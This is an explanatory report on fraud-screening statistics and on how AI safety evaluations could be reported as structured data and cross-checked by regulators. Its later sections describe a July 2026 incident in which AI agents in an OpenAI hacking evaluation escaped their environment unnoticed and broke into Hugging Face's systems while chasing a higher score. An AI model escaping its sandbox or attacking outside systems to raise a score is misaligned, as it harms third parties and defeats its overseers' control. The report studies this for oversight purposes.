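In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used the collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Andersen's former clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to examine the accounts they inherited closely. Dyck and colleagues compared the frauds found at these companies with those found at other companies, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are detected. They also estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in a given year. Both estimates assume that the extra scrutiny exposed nearly all the fraud at Andersen's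 former clients, and that those companies were otherwise fairly typical.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false positives when misreporting is rare. Suppose 5,000 companies file accounts and 1% of them misreport. A screen catches 70% of the misreporting companies and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting | 35 | 15 | 50 |
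| Honest | 495 | 4,455 | 4,950 |
| Total | 530 | 4,470 | 5,000 |

Of the 530 flagged companies, 35 have misreported, so under 7% of the flags are correct. The screen wrongly flags only one honest company in ten, but honest companies outnumber dishonest ones 99 to 1. With the F-score's rates, the same calculation gives about 33 correct flags out of nearly 1,700, or 2%.

The result depends heavily on the share of companies that misreport, which nobody knows. If the share were 10%, as Dyck and colleagues estimate for securities fraud at large companies, the screen would flag 350 misreporting companies and 450 honest ones, so 44% of the flags would be right.

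Hidden fraud also makes a screen look worse than it is. If only a third of the misreporting in the 1% example is ever discovered, about 12 of the 35 correct flags will be confirmed and the other 23 will be recorded as false positives. An agency that later checked its results would conclude that just over 2% of its flags had been right, when the true figure was nearly 7%.

### Why a ranking can still be useful

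If SEC staff picked 530 companies at random, they would expect about five to have misreported. Of the 530 flagged companies, 35 had misreported. Staff who start with the flagged companies will find nearly seven times as many problems for the same amount of reading. With just under 300 people reviewing disclosures, the SEC would have fewer than two flagged companies per reviewer, which is manageable if the first step is to spend an hour reading the filing.

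The same flags would be a bad basis for 530 formal investigations. Covington warns clients that an SEC investigation is burdensome and expensive, and 495 honest companies would have to go through one. A false positive does little harm if a reviewer only has to read a footnote, but much more if lawyers request emails, so the quick checks should come first.

A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose staff apply another screen to the 530 companies, also with a 70% detection rate and a 10% false-positive rate. It would flag about 25 of the 35 misreporting companies and about 50 of the 495 honest ones, so about a third of the companies still flagged would be misreporting. In practice the gain would be smaller, because two accounting tests often go wrong for the same reason. For example, a large genuine order at the end of December raises both accruals and receivables,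 so tests of each could flag the same honest company.

Outside information can help more. Suppose a former employee's allegation is detailed enough to give a 30% chance that a company has misreported. The probability rises to 75% if the screen also flags the company and falls to about 13% if it does not. This assumes the employee was not simply reacting to the same odd figures the screen picked up.

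The ranking failed to flag 15 misreporting companies. If reviewers stopped looking at companies with normal scores, those 15 would be less likely to be caught than before. The law limits this danger by requiring the SEC to review every company at least once every three years.

### Who else finds fraud

Most frauds come to light in ways other than screening. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced who had exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that no single group dominated. Of the cases revealed by someone outside top management, employees revealed 17%, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

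These figures predate XBRL and the SEC's screening models, so the SEC's share may have changed. They also cover only frauds that someone eventually exposed. But the reasons employees were able to expose fraud still apply. A clerk at Harrow may know that a customer does not exist, while a program that reads Harrow's accounts can only detect that an unusually large number of customers have not paid. The clerk also knows which invoices to look at and who asked for them.

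Employees can be mistaken too, and some have a grudge against their employer. Many say nothing because they could lose their jobs. Screening covers every company that files, including those where nobody is willing to talk, and it can run again each quarter at little extra cost.

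## Which parts of an AI safety report can be given as data?

Software can screen company accounts because accountants have already put most of what matters into numbers with agreed definitions. An AI safety report contains some numbers like these, but also judgements and long passages of reasoning. Before an agency can process these reports with software, it has to decide which parts belong in data fields.

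### Numbers, codes and arguments

A model report has three kinds of content. *Quantities* are dates, counts, amounts of compute and test scores. *Coded judgements* are answers, chosen from a short list, to questions such as whether a model reached a danger threshold, who tested it and which safeguards apply. *Arguments* are the reasons why the evidence supports a conclusion, for example that the remaining risk is acceptable.

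Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 includes results, a code and an argument in its section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The results come from about ten kinds of test. The code, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), stands for a tier of risk that calls for stricter safeguards. The argument is that the tests could not rule out this level of risk for Opus 4, which is why Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 safeguards.

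The table adds examples from two other sources. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compares how AI companies test their models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) examines three model reports from spring 2025.

| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| Anthropic released the Claude 4 report on 22 May 2025 | Quantity |
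| Its private test of bioweapons knowledge has 33 questions | Quantity |
| OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on a virology test | Quantity, if the version of the test is known |
| Anthropic ran the final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released | Coded judgement (yes or no) |
| ASL-3 safeguards apply to Claude Opus 4 | Coded judgement |
| The results do not rule out that Opus 4 could give dangerous help | Argument |

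Scores can be given as data, but they need a lot of context. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model troubleshoots laboratory experiments. OpenAI had used a version where the model picks one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which makes the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, where the model must pick every correct answer. According to Reed and colleagues, o3 then scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A database with a single "virology score" column could therefore show o3 as no better than o1, clearly better, or, if someone mixed the versions, much worse.

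Codes depend on their definitions too. ASL-3 is Anthropic's own category, and another developer may set its threshold differently. If each company uses its own categories, an agency will have trouble comparing them, just as an analyst has trouble comparing two companies' custom tags. It can more easily compare codes that mean the same thing everywhere, such as whether an outside group ran the test.

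### What a checkbox leaves out

Anthropic could not have accurately filled in a yes-or-no field for whether Opus 4 had reached a dangerous capability threshold, because it had not determined whether the model was dangerous enough for ASL-3. Adding a "not ruled out" option would solve that problem, but the form would still leave out Anthropic's reasons, which are what an expert would want to challenge.

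*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), includes an invented example that shows how much reasoning a box can leave out. A developer decides in advance that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test is strong evidence that a model cannot troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert. It chooses this threshold because science graduates without special training score 60%, and because multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and the developer must then test further. The developer also admits that about 30% of the questions cover techniques that would rarely matter for a weapon.

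If the form records only "pass" or "fail", a 59% and a 61% look equally conclusive, although the developer thinks only the low score is conclusive. The form also leaves out the admission about irrelevant questions. Suppose a model answers 58 of 100 questions correctly, so the developer ticks "ruled out". If the model got 10 of the 30 less relevant questions right and 48 of the other 70, it scored 69% on the questions that matter most. An official who had read the argument would know to ask for that breakdown.

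*When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, an article on how AI companies document safety, lists what a reader needs to see how a developer got from a test result to a conclusion. This includes what the developer tested, what it compared the result with, the rule for the threshold, the safeguards in place and the remaining uncertainty. Most of these would fit into data fields, but the reasoning that connects them has to stay in prose. A developer could tag that passage as a block of text, as companies already do with their descriptions of cybersecurity risk, and link it to the test records it relies on.

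### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM, published in August 2025, is a checklist of 28 criteria. It covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) that measure chemical and biological capabilities.

| Group | Examples of what a developer reports | Kind of content |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The misuse the test is about; the score that would rule it out | Arguments, some quantities |
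| Construction, grading and scoring | Number of questions; answer format; who or what graded the answers | Quantities and codes |
| Elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance | Exact model version; active safeguards; prompts and tools | Codes and description |
| Model performance | Average score; confidence interval; number of runs | Quantities |
| Baseline performance | Number of human participants; their qualifications and scores | Quantities and description |
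| Interpretation | Overall conclusion; evidence that would have changed it | Arguments |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement, worth half a point, and a fuller one, worth a whole point. For uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval. For full credit, the developer must also give the number of runs and present the figures clearly. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in the report.

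Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Reed and colleagues found that the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, taken together, at least partly met 16 of the 23. Individual tests met fewer. No test in the Gemini report even partly met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, and the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. None of the three reports gave a sample question, the full details of elicitation, or specific conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

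This marking took a lot of human work. For most tests, two analysts judged each criterion separately, then all three researchers met to settle disagreements, sometimes by majority vote. They also invited the companies to object. Software could check that a field for the number of questions contains a number, but whether a report gives "sufficient detail" about elicitation is a matter of opinion.

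STREAM is therefore a good list of what a schema should include, but it is not a schema itself, because developers can satisfy it entirely in prose. It also measures only the quality of reporting, so a company could get full marks for a thorough account of a badly designed test or a very dangerous model.

### The five blocks of Every Eval Ever

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, supply a schema. Each record describes one run of an evaluation in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and has five blocks:

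- **Source:** who produced the result, and whether it came from a run or from a document such as a paper
- **Model:** which model the evaluator tested and how it got access
- **Configuration:** settings such as the maximum length of an answer and the temperature, which controls how much the answers vary
- **Results:** the score, its uncertainty and how to read it
- **Individual answers:** an optional file with each question, answer and score

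One field in the source block records whether the evaluator was the model's developer, an independent party or the person submitting the record. The results block specifies whether a low score is good or bad. A score of 0.31 would be encouraging on a test of how often a model writes toxic text, but poor on a test of how often it writes working code.

The same model can get very different scores from different harnesses. For example, evaluators reported both 63.7 and 48.8 for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. Every Eval Ever keeps both results, along with the information that explains the gap.

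The individual answers can reveal errors that can't be seen in an average. Batzner and colleagues reran some public tests of Pythia, a family of open models, and found that its official score on one test was zero because the recorded answers were blank. In the rerun, the models gave answers and scored slightly above zero.

Converters turn the logs of three popular evaluation programs, including Inspect from the UK AI Security Institute, into records, so contributors do not have to type most of this in. A validator then checks each record for required fields and valid values. Developers who already keep such logs could probably produce safety data with much less effort than a company needs to tag its financial accounts.

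The schema accepts incomplete records because evaluators often publish results without disclosing all their settings. Batzner and colleagues found that, on average across 31 sources and formats, every record included the model's name, but only 23% included the temperature and 30% included the number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate. Evaluators can put anything the schema does not cover into a field for additional details, but this has the same drawback as a custom tag.

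### The path behind a score

A single name such as "MATH" can refer to several tests. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, deal with this by giving every score a path of up to five levels. They use the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH:

| Level | Meaning | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related tests | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that combines several tests, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
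| Benchmark | The particular test | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the test | Advanced math |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

With this path, a reader would not confuse the score with a result on another part of MATH. The two versions of the virology test could also have different paths. The levels in a path are similar to dimensions in XBRL, which distinguish a company's European revenue from its total revenue.

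Evaluation Cards combine run records from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the tests and models. Software matches the names that different sources use for the same model, such as "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4", to group its results. Reuel and colleagues used the system to audit about 102,000 published results, nearly all of which lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), a separate project with a similar name, puts a model's results on a short form. The card for the open model Qwen3-4B-Base has "N.A." in every field for safety tests and outside risk assessments, which makes the gap easy to notice. The card for another open model, OLMo 2, gives a safety score of 80.6 but "N.A." for the metric, so a reader can't tell what the score measures.

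### Who uses these formats?

No frontier developer appears to file its safety reports in any of these formats. People at frontier companies were among the 23 experts who commented on STREAM, but outside researchers applied it to the three reports from 2025.

Every Eval Ever has spread faster, mainly among researchers and open-source projects. By May 2026 its database covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Five companies made 23 of the 24 AI systems that appear most often, but the companies may not have taken part, because anyone can create a record from a public leaderboard or a paper. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the project, offers a "verified" mark to organisations that submit results through their own accounts.

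Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, started a similar service in February 2026. InfoQ (2026) reported that developers can add a file of evaluation results to a model's page and that the service was still in beta. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to send a record there. Drupal, an open-source project for building websites, has proposed using the schema for its own AI tests.

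The Illinois requirement for machine-readable risk summaries could give frontier developers a reason to adopt one of these formats. A worked example shows that they would still have to add a way to record decisions based on test results.

### One cyber evaluation as a record

Suppose an invented company, Tarn AI, tests its new model on 40 hacking exercises. In each one, the model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of text. The company gives the model ten attempts at each exercise and counts the exercise as solved if any attempt succeeds.

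| Field | Entry | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Schema version | 1.2 | Code |
| Model version tested | tarn-4-0803 | Code |
| Model version released | tarn-4-0821 | Code |
| Test and version | Tarn Cyber Range 2.0, all 40 exercises | Code and quantity |
| Harness version | range-runner 3.1, two-hour limit per attempt | Code and quantity |
| Date of test | 5 August 2026 | Quantity |
| Attempts | 10 per exercise, 400 in total | Quantity |
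| Score | 22 of 40 exercises solved (55%) | Quantity |
| Uncertainty | 95% confidence interval, 40% to 70% | Quantity |
| Decision threshold | 60%, set on 1 July 2026 | Quantity |
| Outcome | Below threshold | Coded judgement |
| Evaluator | Tarn AI's own staff | Coded judgement |
| Safeguards during test | Refusal training active; 14 attempts refused | Code and quantity |
| Known limits | Solutions to 12 exercises are public; the time limit ended 31 attempts | Description |
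| Argument | Link to section 5.3 of the model report | Tagged prose |

The number of attempts can change the score a great deal. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic reported results on hacking exercises with 30 attempts and OpenAI with 12. If a model has a 5% chance of solving an exercise on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% with 12 attempts and 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79% with 30. Without a field for the number of attempts, an official comparing the two scores might think that one model was much more capable.

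Tarn calculated the confidence interval as 0.55 ± 1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40), which is 55% plus or minus about 15 percentage points. This treats the 40 exercises as a random sample of similar ones. "Below threshold" is correct under Tarn's rule, but it doesn't give much reassurance because the 60% threshold is well inside the interval. If the model had solved two more exercises, it would have reached the threshold.

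The known limits matter because the margin is narrow. If the model had seen the public solutions in training, 55% may overstate its ability. If some of the 31 attempts that ran out of time were close to success, 55% may understate it. Software could present these facts next to the margin, but a person would have to decide whether to ask Tarn for more tests. Software could also flag that Tarn tested one version and released another. The difference might be a trivial update or 18 days of further training, and Tarn would have to explain it in the argument.

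Most of these fields fit into the blocks of Every Eval Ever. The decision threshold and the outcome do not appear to have their own fields, so Tarn would have to put them in the field for additional details. A research schema can reasonably lack these fields because research scores rarely trigger decisions, but for a safety regulator the threshold is one of the most important items in the record.

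### Two proposals close to existing law

The confidential summaries of risk from internal use are even less standardised than model reports. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes a common guide. A developer could use it to write one kind of report that suits SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code of practice.

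The guide asks for both data and argument. According to the institute's summary, it divides the risk into two threat vectors, one of which is the company's own insiders, and three risk factors. The developer reports key indicators for each of the six combinations. The developer writes a new report, arguing that the use is safe, whenever it begins using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The indicators about insiders are mainly for regulators, and the developer would leave them out of the public summary.

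A tagged report could easily make that division by marking each item as public or confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that developers base their public disclosures on the confidential summaries and redact what is sensitive. Developers would then have less to write, and the two documents would be less likely to contradict each other by accident. But the paper warns that outsiders can find it hard to confirm a report without access to the models, which a common format does not give them.

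The other proposal would add AI disclosures to the financial reporting system. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that public companies report important AI incidents on Form 8-K, which they use to announce major events within four business days. Companies would also add a section to their annual reports on how they use AI, who oversees it, its main risks and which suppliers they depend on. They would label the main items in Inline XBRL.

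To show the need for this, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results. A language model classified the tone of the filings it could read, and rated about two-thirds as positive. Companies rarely mentioned safety. They most often used a voluntary category for miscellaneous events, perhaps because no other category clearly applied.

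The proposal's advantage is that the SEC already has the forms, filing system and staff. But it would not replace a safety report, because companies would only have to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A faulty model that sets the wrong price for thousands of loans would meet that test. Tarn's narrow miss on its cyber threshold might not, unless it affected the company's operations, customers or results. Strauss and colleagues prefer this test to what they call "arbitrary technical thresholds", but a capability can endanger the public long before it affects the company's business.

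OpenAI and Anthropic also did not have to file these forms, because they were private companies when the brief appeared in October 2025. Strauss and colleagues propose changing the law so that companies that raise very large sums privately have to report like public ones, a much bigger reform than adding a few tags. The Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft for testing, takes a voluntary approach and helps companies decide which important information about AI belongs in their formal financial reports.

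### Is it too early to fix the fields?

Unlike accounting standards, which change slowly, an AI test can become useless within months. This happens when it *saturates*, meaning that most new models score too highly for the test to distinguish between them. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that public biology benchmarks saturate rapidly and that it is uncertain what they imply about real risk. Benchmarks still made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. If regulators built a reporting form around benchmark scores, they would soon be collecting precise figures of little use.

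The virology test shows how quickly a field on a form could become obsolete. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's o3 report came out, so a form designed a few weeks earlier might have required the easier version. Once an official form includes a test, developers may keep running it just to complete the form, and spend less time on better tests. The form could also lead them to favour what is easy to count. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 drew on expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to get harmful help from the model) and trials with human participants, and the first version of STREAM covers neither.

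AI systems are changing as well. Someone reviewing version 0.2.2 of the Every Eval Ever schema asked how to report a system that passes work between several models. According to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*, this would have to wait for a more modular schema. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, still calls evaluation a "rapidly evolving field" in its guidance on good practice.

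Supporters of structured reporting can reply that a schema doesn't have to specify which test to use. Tarn could replace its cyber range next year and enter the new one's name in the same field. Batzner and colleagues plan for such changes by numbering each version of the schema and adding fields without rewriting old records. Evaluation Cards have a field that shows whether a test is still in use or something newer has replaced it. American companies already file their accounts under an official taxonomy that changes every year.

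If regulators accept incomplete records, developers can file what they have before everyone agrees on what a full record should contain. The EvalEval Coalition displays missing items next to disclosed ones on the principle that "Gaps are data". An agency could likewise learn from a field that a developer left empty for three models in a row.

This reply is convincing about file formats but less so about comparisons over time. If Tarn moves to a harder test and its score drops from 55% to 30%, a new schema version will keep both records readable, but readers won't be able to tell from them whether the model became more or less capable. To find out, Tarn would have to run at least one model on both tests. And if every field is optional, many will stay empty, as the 23% rate for temperature suggests.

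A sensible compromise would be to require a small set of fields: the exact model version, the test and its version, the harness, the number of attempts, the score, the threshold and the evaluator. These would suit almost any scored test, whether it concerns viruses or hacking. A developer that cannot safely disclose one of them could enter "withheld" with a reason and have an independent body confirm the details, as STREAM already allows.

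## What could a regulator cross-check?

Even a small set of required fields would let an agency compare statements that ought to agree. Software can pair records about the same thing by matching fields such as the exact model version, test and date, then compare their other fields. Incorrect pairing causes false alarms. For example, if the software pairs scores from two successive versions of a model, it will find a difference that isn't evidence of an inconsistency.

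| Comparison | Fields that pair the records | Fields to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Two places in one report | Model version, item | Any repeated date, score or total |
| A developer's successive reports | Model or incident, report number, date of report | All values, plus corrections and the reasons for them |
| Filings to different governments | Model version or incident, date to which the facts apply | Release date, compute, incident dates, conclusions about risk |
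| Developer and outside tester | Model version, test and version, harness | Score, uncertainty, safeguards, period examined |
| Developer's incident report and the affected party's account | Stolen credentials, hostnames, accounts, dates | Start, detection and disclosure dates; systems and data affected |

### Two figures in one report

Statements in a single report should be the easiest to compare, because the same people published them on the same day. For example, Reuel and colleagues, whose Evaluation Cards trace each score to its source, count 101,843 evaluation results in the abstract of their paper's 9 June 2026 version and 101,955 in the body. Their system rebuilds its data every day, so they may have updated the total in only one place. The difference is about 0.1% and would hardly affect their findings.

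In another mismatch, Reuel and colleagues mention 10 interviews in the abstract and 12 interviewees in the introduction, which could both be right if some people were interviewed together. A third is harder to explain. In an appendix, they add 37 benchmarks to 518 to get 555, merge 15 pairs of duplicates, and report 635 benchmarks instead of 540.

If both totals had the same tag, software could find the first mismatch. Checking the benchmark count would require a rule that repeats the arithmetic, like the rules that check sums in an XBRL filing. An agency could apply similar rules to the record of Tarn AI, the invented developer: 40 exercises with 10 attempts each should make 400 attempts, and 22 solved exercises out of 40 should make 55%. A failed check means that one of the figures is wrong or that they count different things. It doesn't show which, and it is very weak evidence of intent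 to mislead.

### A developer's successive reports

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of OpenAI's test environment and into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. An agent is a program in which a model works through a long task by itself, using software tools. OpenAI was measuring how well the agents could hack, and the agents were trying to improve their score. OpenAI gave public accounts on 21 July, 28 July, 5 August and 26 August, and some details changed from one account to the next.

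Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, noticed that OpenAI changed its description of one of the models. The company first called it a "pre-release model", which suggests an upcoming public release, and a week later called it "an internal-only prototype". OpenAI had also named two models as part of a larger "combination", and its president, Greg Brockman, stressed that the company had mentioned only two of them. In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August, OpenAI said that two models were involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

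The date of the first contact between the companies differs between sources. Willison's summary of OpenAI's conference presentation, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), lists it under 16 July, but OpenAI's later report gives 17 July. The difference could be a mistake or a matter of time zones, since OpenAI used UTC for its table of events and the evening of 16 July in California is already 17 July in UTC.

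If release status had been a coded field, software would have flagged the change from "planned for release" to "internal only". That would prove only that OpenAI had changed its description, so an official would still have to ask whether the company had changed its plans, corrected a mistake or used misleading wording the first time.

Corrections are normal while an investigation continues. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach argues that the real failure would be to change a claim silently, because a dated correction keeps a record of what the company knew at each stage. Hugging Face came close to this on 29 July, when, according to Forlini, it "quietly updated" a post to clarify that the cloud company Modal had not been hacked. The agents had broken into an application that one of Modal's customers ran on Modal.

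An agency could avoid this problem by never overwriting a filing. Batzner and colleagues' Every Eval Ever database works this way. No one can edit a record after it is accepted, so contributors have to correct or retract it openly. Under a similar rule, a developer submitting a second filing would name the one it replaces, list the changed fields and give a reason for each change.

Successive reports could also reveal a possible breach of the law. Suppose Tarn's danger threshold is 60% in one model report and 70% in the next. Tarn may have good reasons, but if this is a material change to its framework, the state laws require it to publish the change with reasons within 30 days. Software could look for that notice. If there is none, an official could ask Tarn whether the law required one.

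### Filings to different governments

A developer may describe the same model or incident to three American states and the EU's AI Office. A contradiction between two of these filings would be serious, but the rules also produce harmless differences.

On the EU form, for example, a provider might report 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute to the AI Office and only "10²⁶" to a national authority. These entries differ but are consistent, so software should flag the pair only if the exact figure doesn't fit the rounded one, such as when the national authority's entry is 10²⁵.

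Different deadlines are a less obvious reason for reports to disagree. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the Hugging Face breach. The New York and Illinois laws were not in force, and it is debatable whether the breach met any state's definition of a critical safety incident. But if all three laws had applied from that date, OpenAI would have had to report to New York and Illinois by 23 July and to California by 4 August. Between those deadlines, Hugging Face published a detailed timeline, and OpenAI changed its description of the model and disclosed that the agents had used four accounts on outside services. OpenAI could therefore have sent New York and California honest reports that disagreed about the model and the accounts.

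Each filing needs an "as of" date for its facts as well as a submission date. Internal-use summaries also need the first and last day they cover, because developers can arrange different schedules with California and New York. If two filings describe the same model version as of the same date but give different release dates or risk conclusions, the developer should have to explain the difference. At least one of the statements may be false, although the exemption for reasonable, good-faith statements would still apply.

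Cross-checking is difficult in practice because each agency sees only the confidential filings it receives. If their confidentiality rules allow it, agencies could exchange a few fields, such as model version, dates and outcome, without sharing the full documents.

### A developer and an outside tester

An outside result is a stronger check because it doesn't come from the developer, but it is often missing. Reuel and colleagues used Evaluation Cards to audit about 102,000 public results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks.

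| Finding | Rate | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Only one party reported a result | 98.2% | 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark |
| Scores from different parties differed by more than the threshold | 7.2% | The roughly 900 pairs with several parties |
| Scores from different organisations differed by more than the threshold | 51.9% | 181 groups in which several organisations reported the same metric |
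| At least one basic setting was missing | 96.5% | 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric |

To measure disagreement, the researchers took the highest and lowest scores that different parties reported for the same model, benchmark and metric. If one party had reported several scores with different settings, they averaged those first where necessary. They then divided the gap by the full range of the scale and flagged anything above 5%:

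(highest score − lowest score) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05

The system flags scores of 71 and 64 on a scale from 0 to 100 because they differ by 7% of the scale's range. It also flags scores of 3.9 and 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, which differ by 7.5% of the range (0.3 / 4).

The 51.9% rate represents 94 of only 181 groups. These groups are not a random sample, since someone had a reason to test each model again, so the rate does not mean that outsiders disagree with half of what developers report.

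Some flags may also come from matching the wrong records, because the software has to recognise when different names refer to the same thing. In a check of 200 names of each type, it was right for 98.3% of models, 86.7% of metrics and 77.4% of benchmarks. If these errors were independent and equally common across results, it would get all three names right only about 66% of the time (0.983 × 0.867 × 0.774). Official codes for models and tests would remove much of this problem.

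When two scores differ, the missing settings make it hard to find out why. The basic settings in the audit were temperature and maximum answer length, plus the harness, plan and limits for tests of agents. Temperature was missing from 93.9% of combinations and maximum length from 95.6%. For tests of agents, the plan and limits were always missing. On 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic fields and developers filled in none.

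The audit mostly covers capability tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and differing scores on those tests do not show disagreement about whether a model's safeguards work. Results reported only by the developer were rarer on safety benchmarks (0.8%) than on tests of agents (15.1%). But these safety benchmarks are public and cover problems such as toxic language, while some of the most important safety tests are private. For example, outsiders cannot repeat Anthropic's 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge unless Anthropic gives them the questions.

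### Different scores can both be right

The two MMLU scores for LLaMA 65B, 63.7 and 48.8, differ by nearly three times the audit's threshold. Batzner and colleagues trace the gap to different evaluation harnesses, but an official who saw only the scores might suspect that someone had inflated the higher one.

Both scores can also be useful, so a regulator should keep them. If Tarn's model solved 50% of a set of puzzles with a standard harness and 80% with one Tarn designed for it, the lower score would be better for comparing the model with other companies' models on the standard harness. The higher score might be a better guide to what the model can do with tools built for it, which matters more for judging whether a model is dangerous.

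Two honest results can also differ by chance, and the audit's 5% threshold doesn't account for this. Suppose Tarn's model has a 55% chance of solving any hacking exercise, and two testers each give it 40 exercises. Their scores will differ by more than 5 percentage points about 57% of the time. With 1,000 exercises each, they would do so only about 2% of the time. A fixed threshold therefore flags small tests far too often, and many dangerous-capability tests are small because good questions are expensive to write.

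A better rule compares the gap with the uncertainty of both scores. If Tarn reports 55% and an outside tester gets 65%, each on 40 exercises, the standard error of the difference is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40 + 0.65 × 0.35 / 40), or about 11 percentage points. The 10-point gap is smaller than one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. At the usual 95% confidence level, a gap would have to exceed about 21 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

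The official should still follow it up, because the outside score is above Tarn's danger threshold of 60% and Tarn's score is below it. Even if both testers were honest, the evidence is too weak to support a confident answer either way, and she could ask for a larger test. If the two testers had used the same model version, exercises, harness and safeguards and still got scores 30 points apart, she would have good reason to ask for Tarn's logs.

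Outside reviewers may also examine only part of an event. After the Hugging Face breach, two staff members of METR and one of Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) stated in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, apart from exceptions they noted, OpenAI had redacted no information important to their conclusions. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July.

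OpenAI's report covers April until late July, including an attack by agents on the company's infrastructure on 19 July. If the outside report leaves out that attack, it doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because the attack fell outside the agreed period. If the reports have no fields for the period examined and who chose it, software could wrongly flag the omission as a disagreement, or an official could wrongly take it as confirmation that nothing else had happened.

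### A developer and the company its agents attacked

The breach is also the best available example of how a regulator could compare an incident report with an affected party's account. For four days after Hugging Face publicly described the attack, it did not know whose model was responsible, and OpenAI did not realise that its agents had carried it out. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's report provide most of the timeline.

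| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | | Finds that someone has taken over an internal software server used by its agents |
| 7 | | Resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 8 | | Agents reach the internet unnoticed |
| 11 to 13 | Agents break into its production systems; it detects the intrusion, though the exact date is unclear | Does not notice the attack |
| 16 | Discloses the breach; does not know which model was used; has told law enforcement | |
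| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 | | Gets an alert about its own systems and begins stopping the evaluation; sees no link |
| 20 | Confirms that it has already replaced two of the stolen credentials | Finds Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, makes the link and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 | | Discloses that its models were involved |

Public accounts differ on when Hugging Face detected the intrusion. On Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had done so "earlier this week". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last action the company recovered was on Monday 13 July, which suggests that it detected the attack on Saturday 11 July. Perhaps the first alert came on Saturday and staff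 understood it on Monday. An incident form should ask when the first alert came and when staff understood it.

OpenAI had warnings too. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to the hacking evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff found the compromised server. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so the due date depends on whether discovery means finding a compromised server or learning that the company's agents have attacked someone else.

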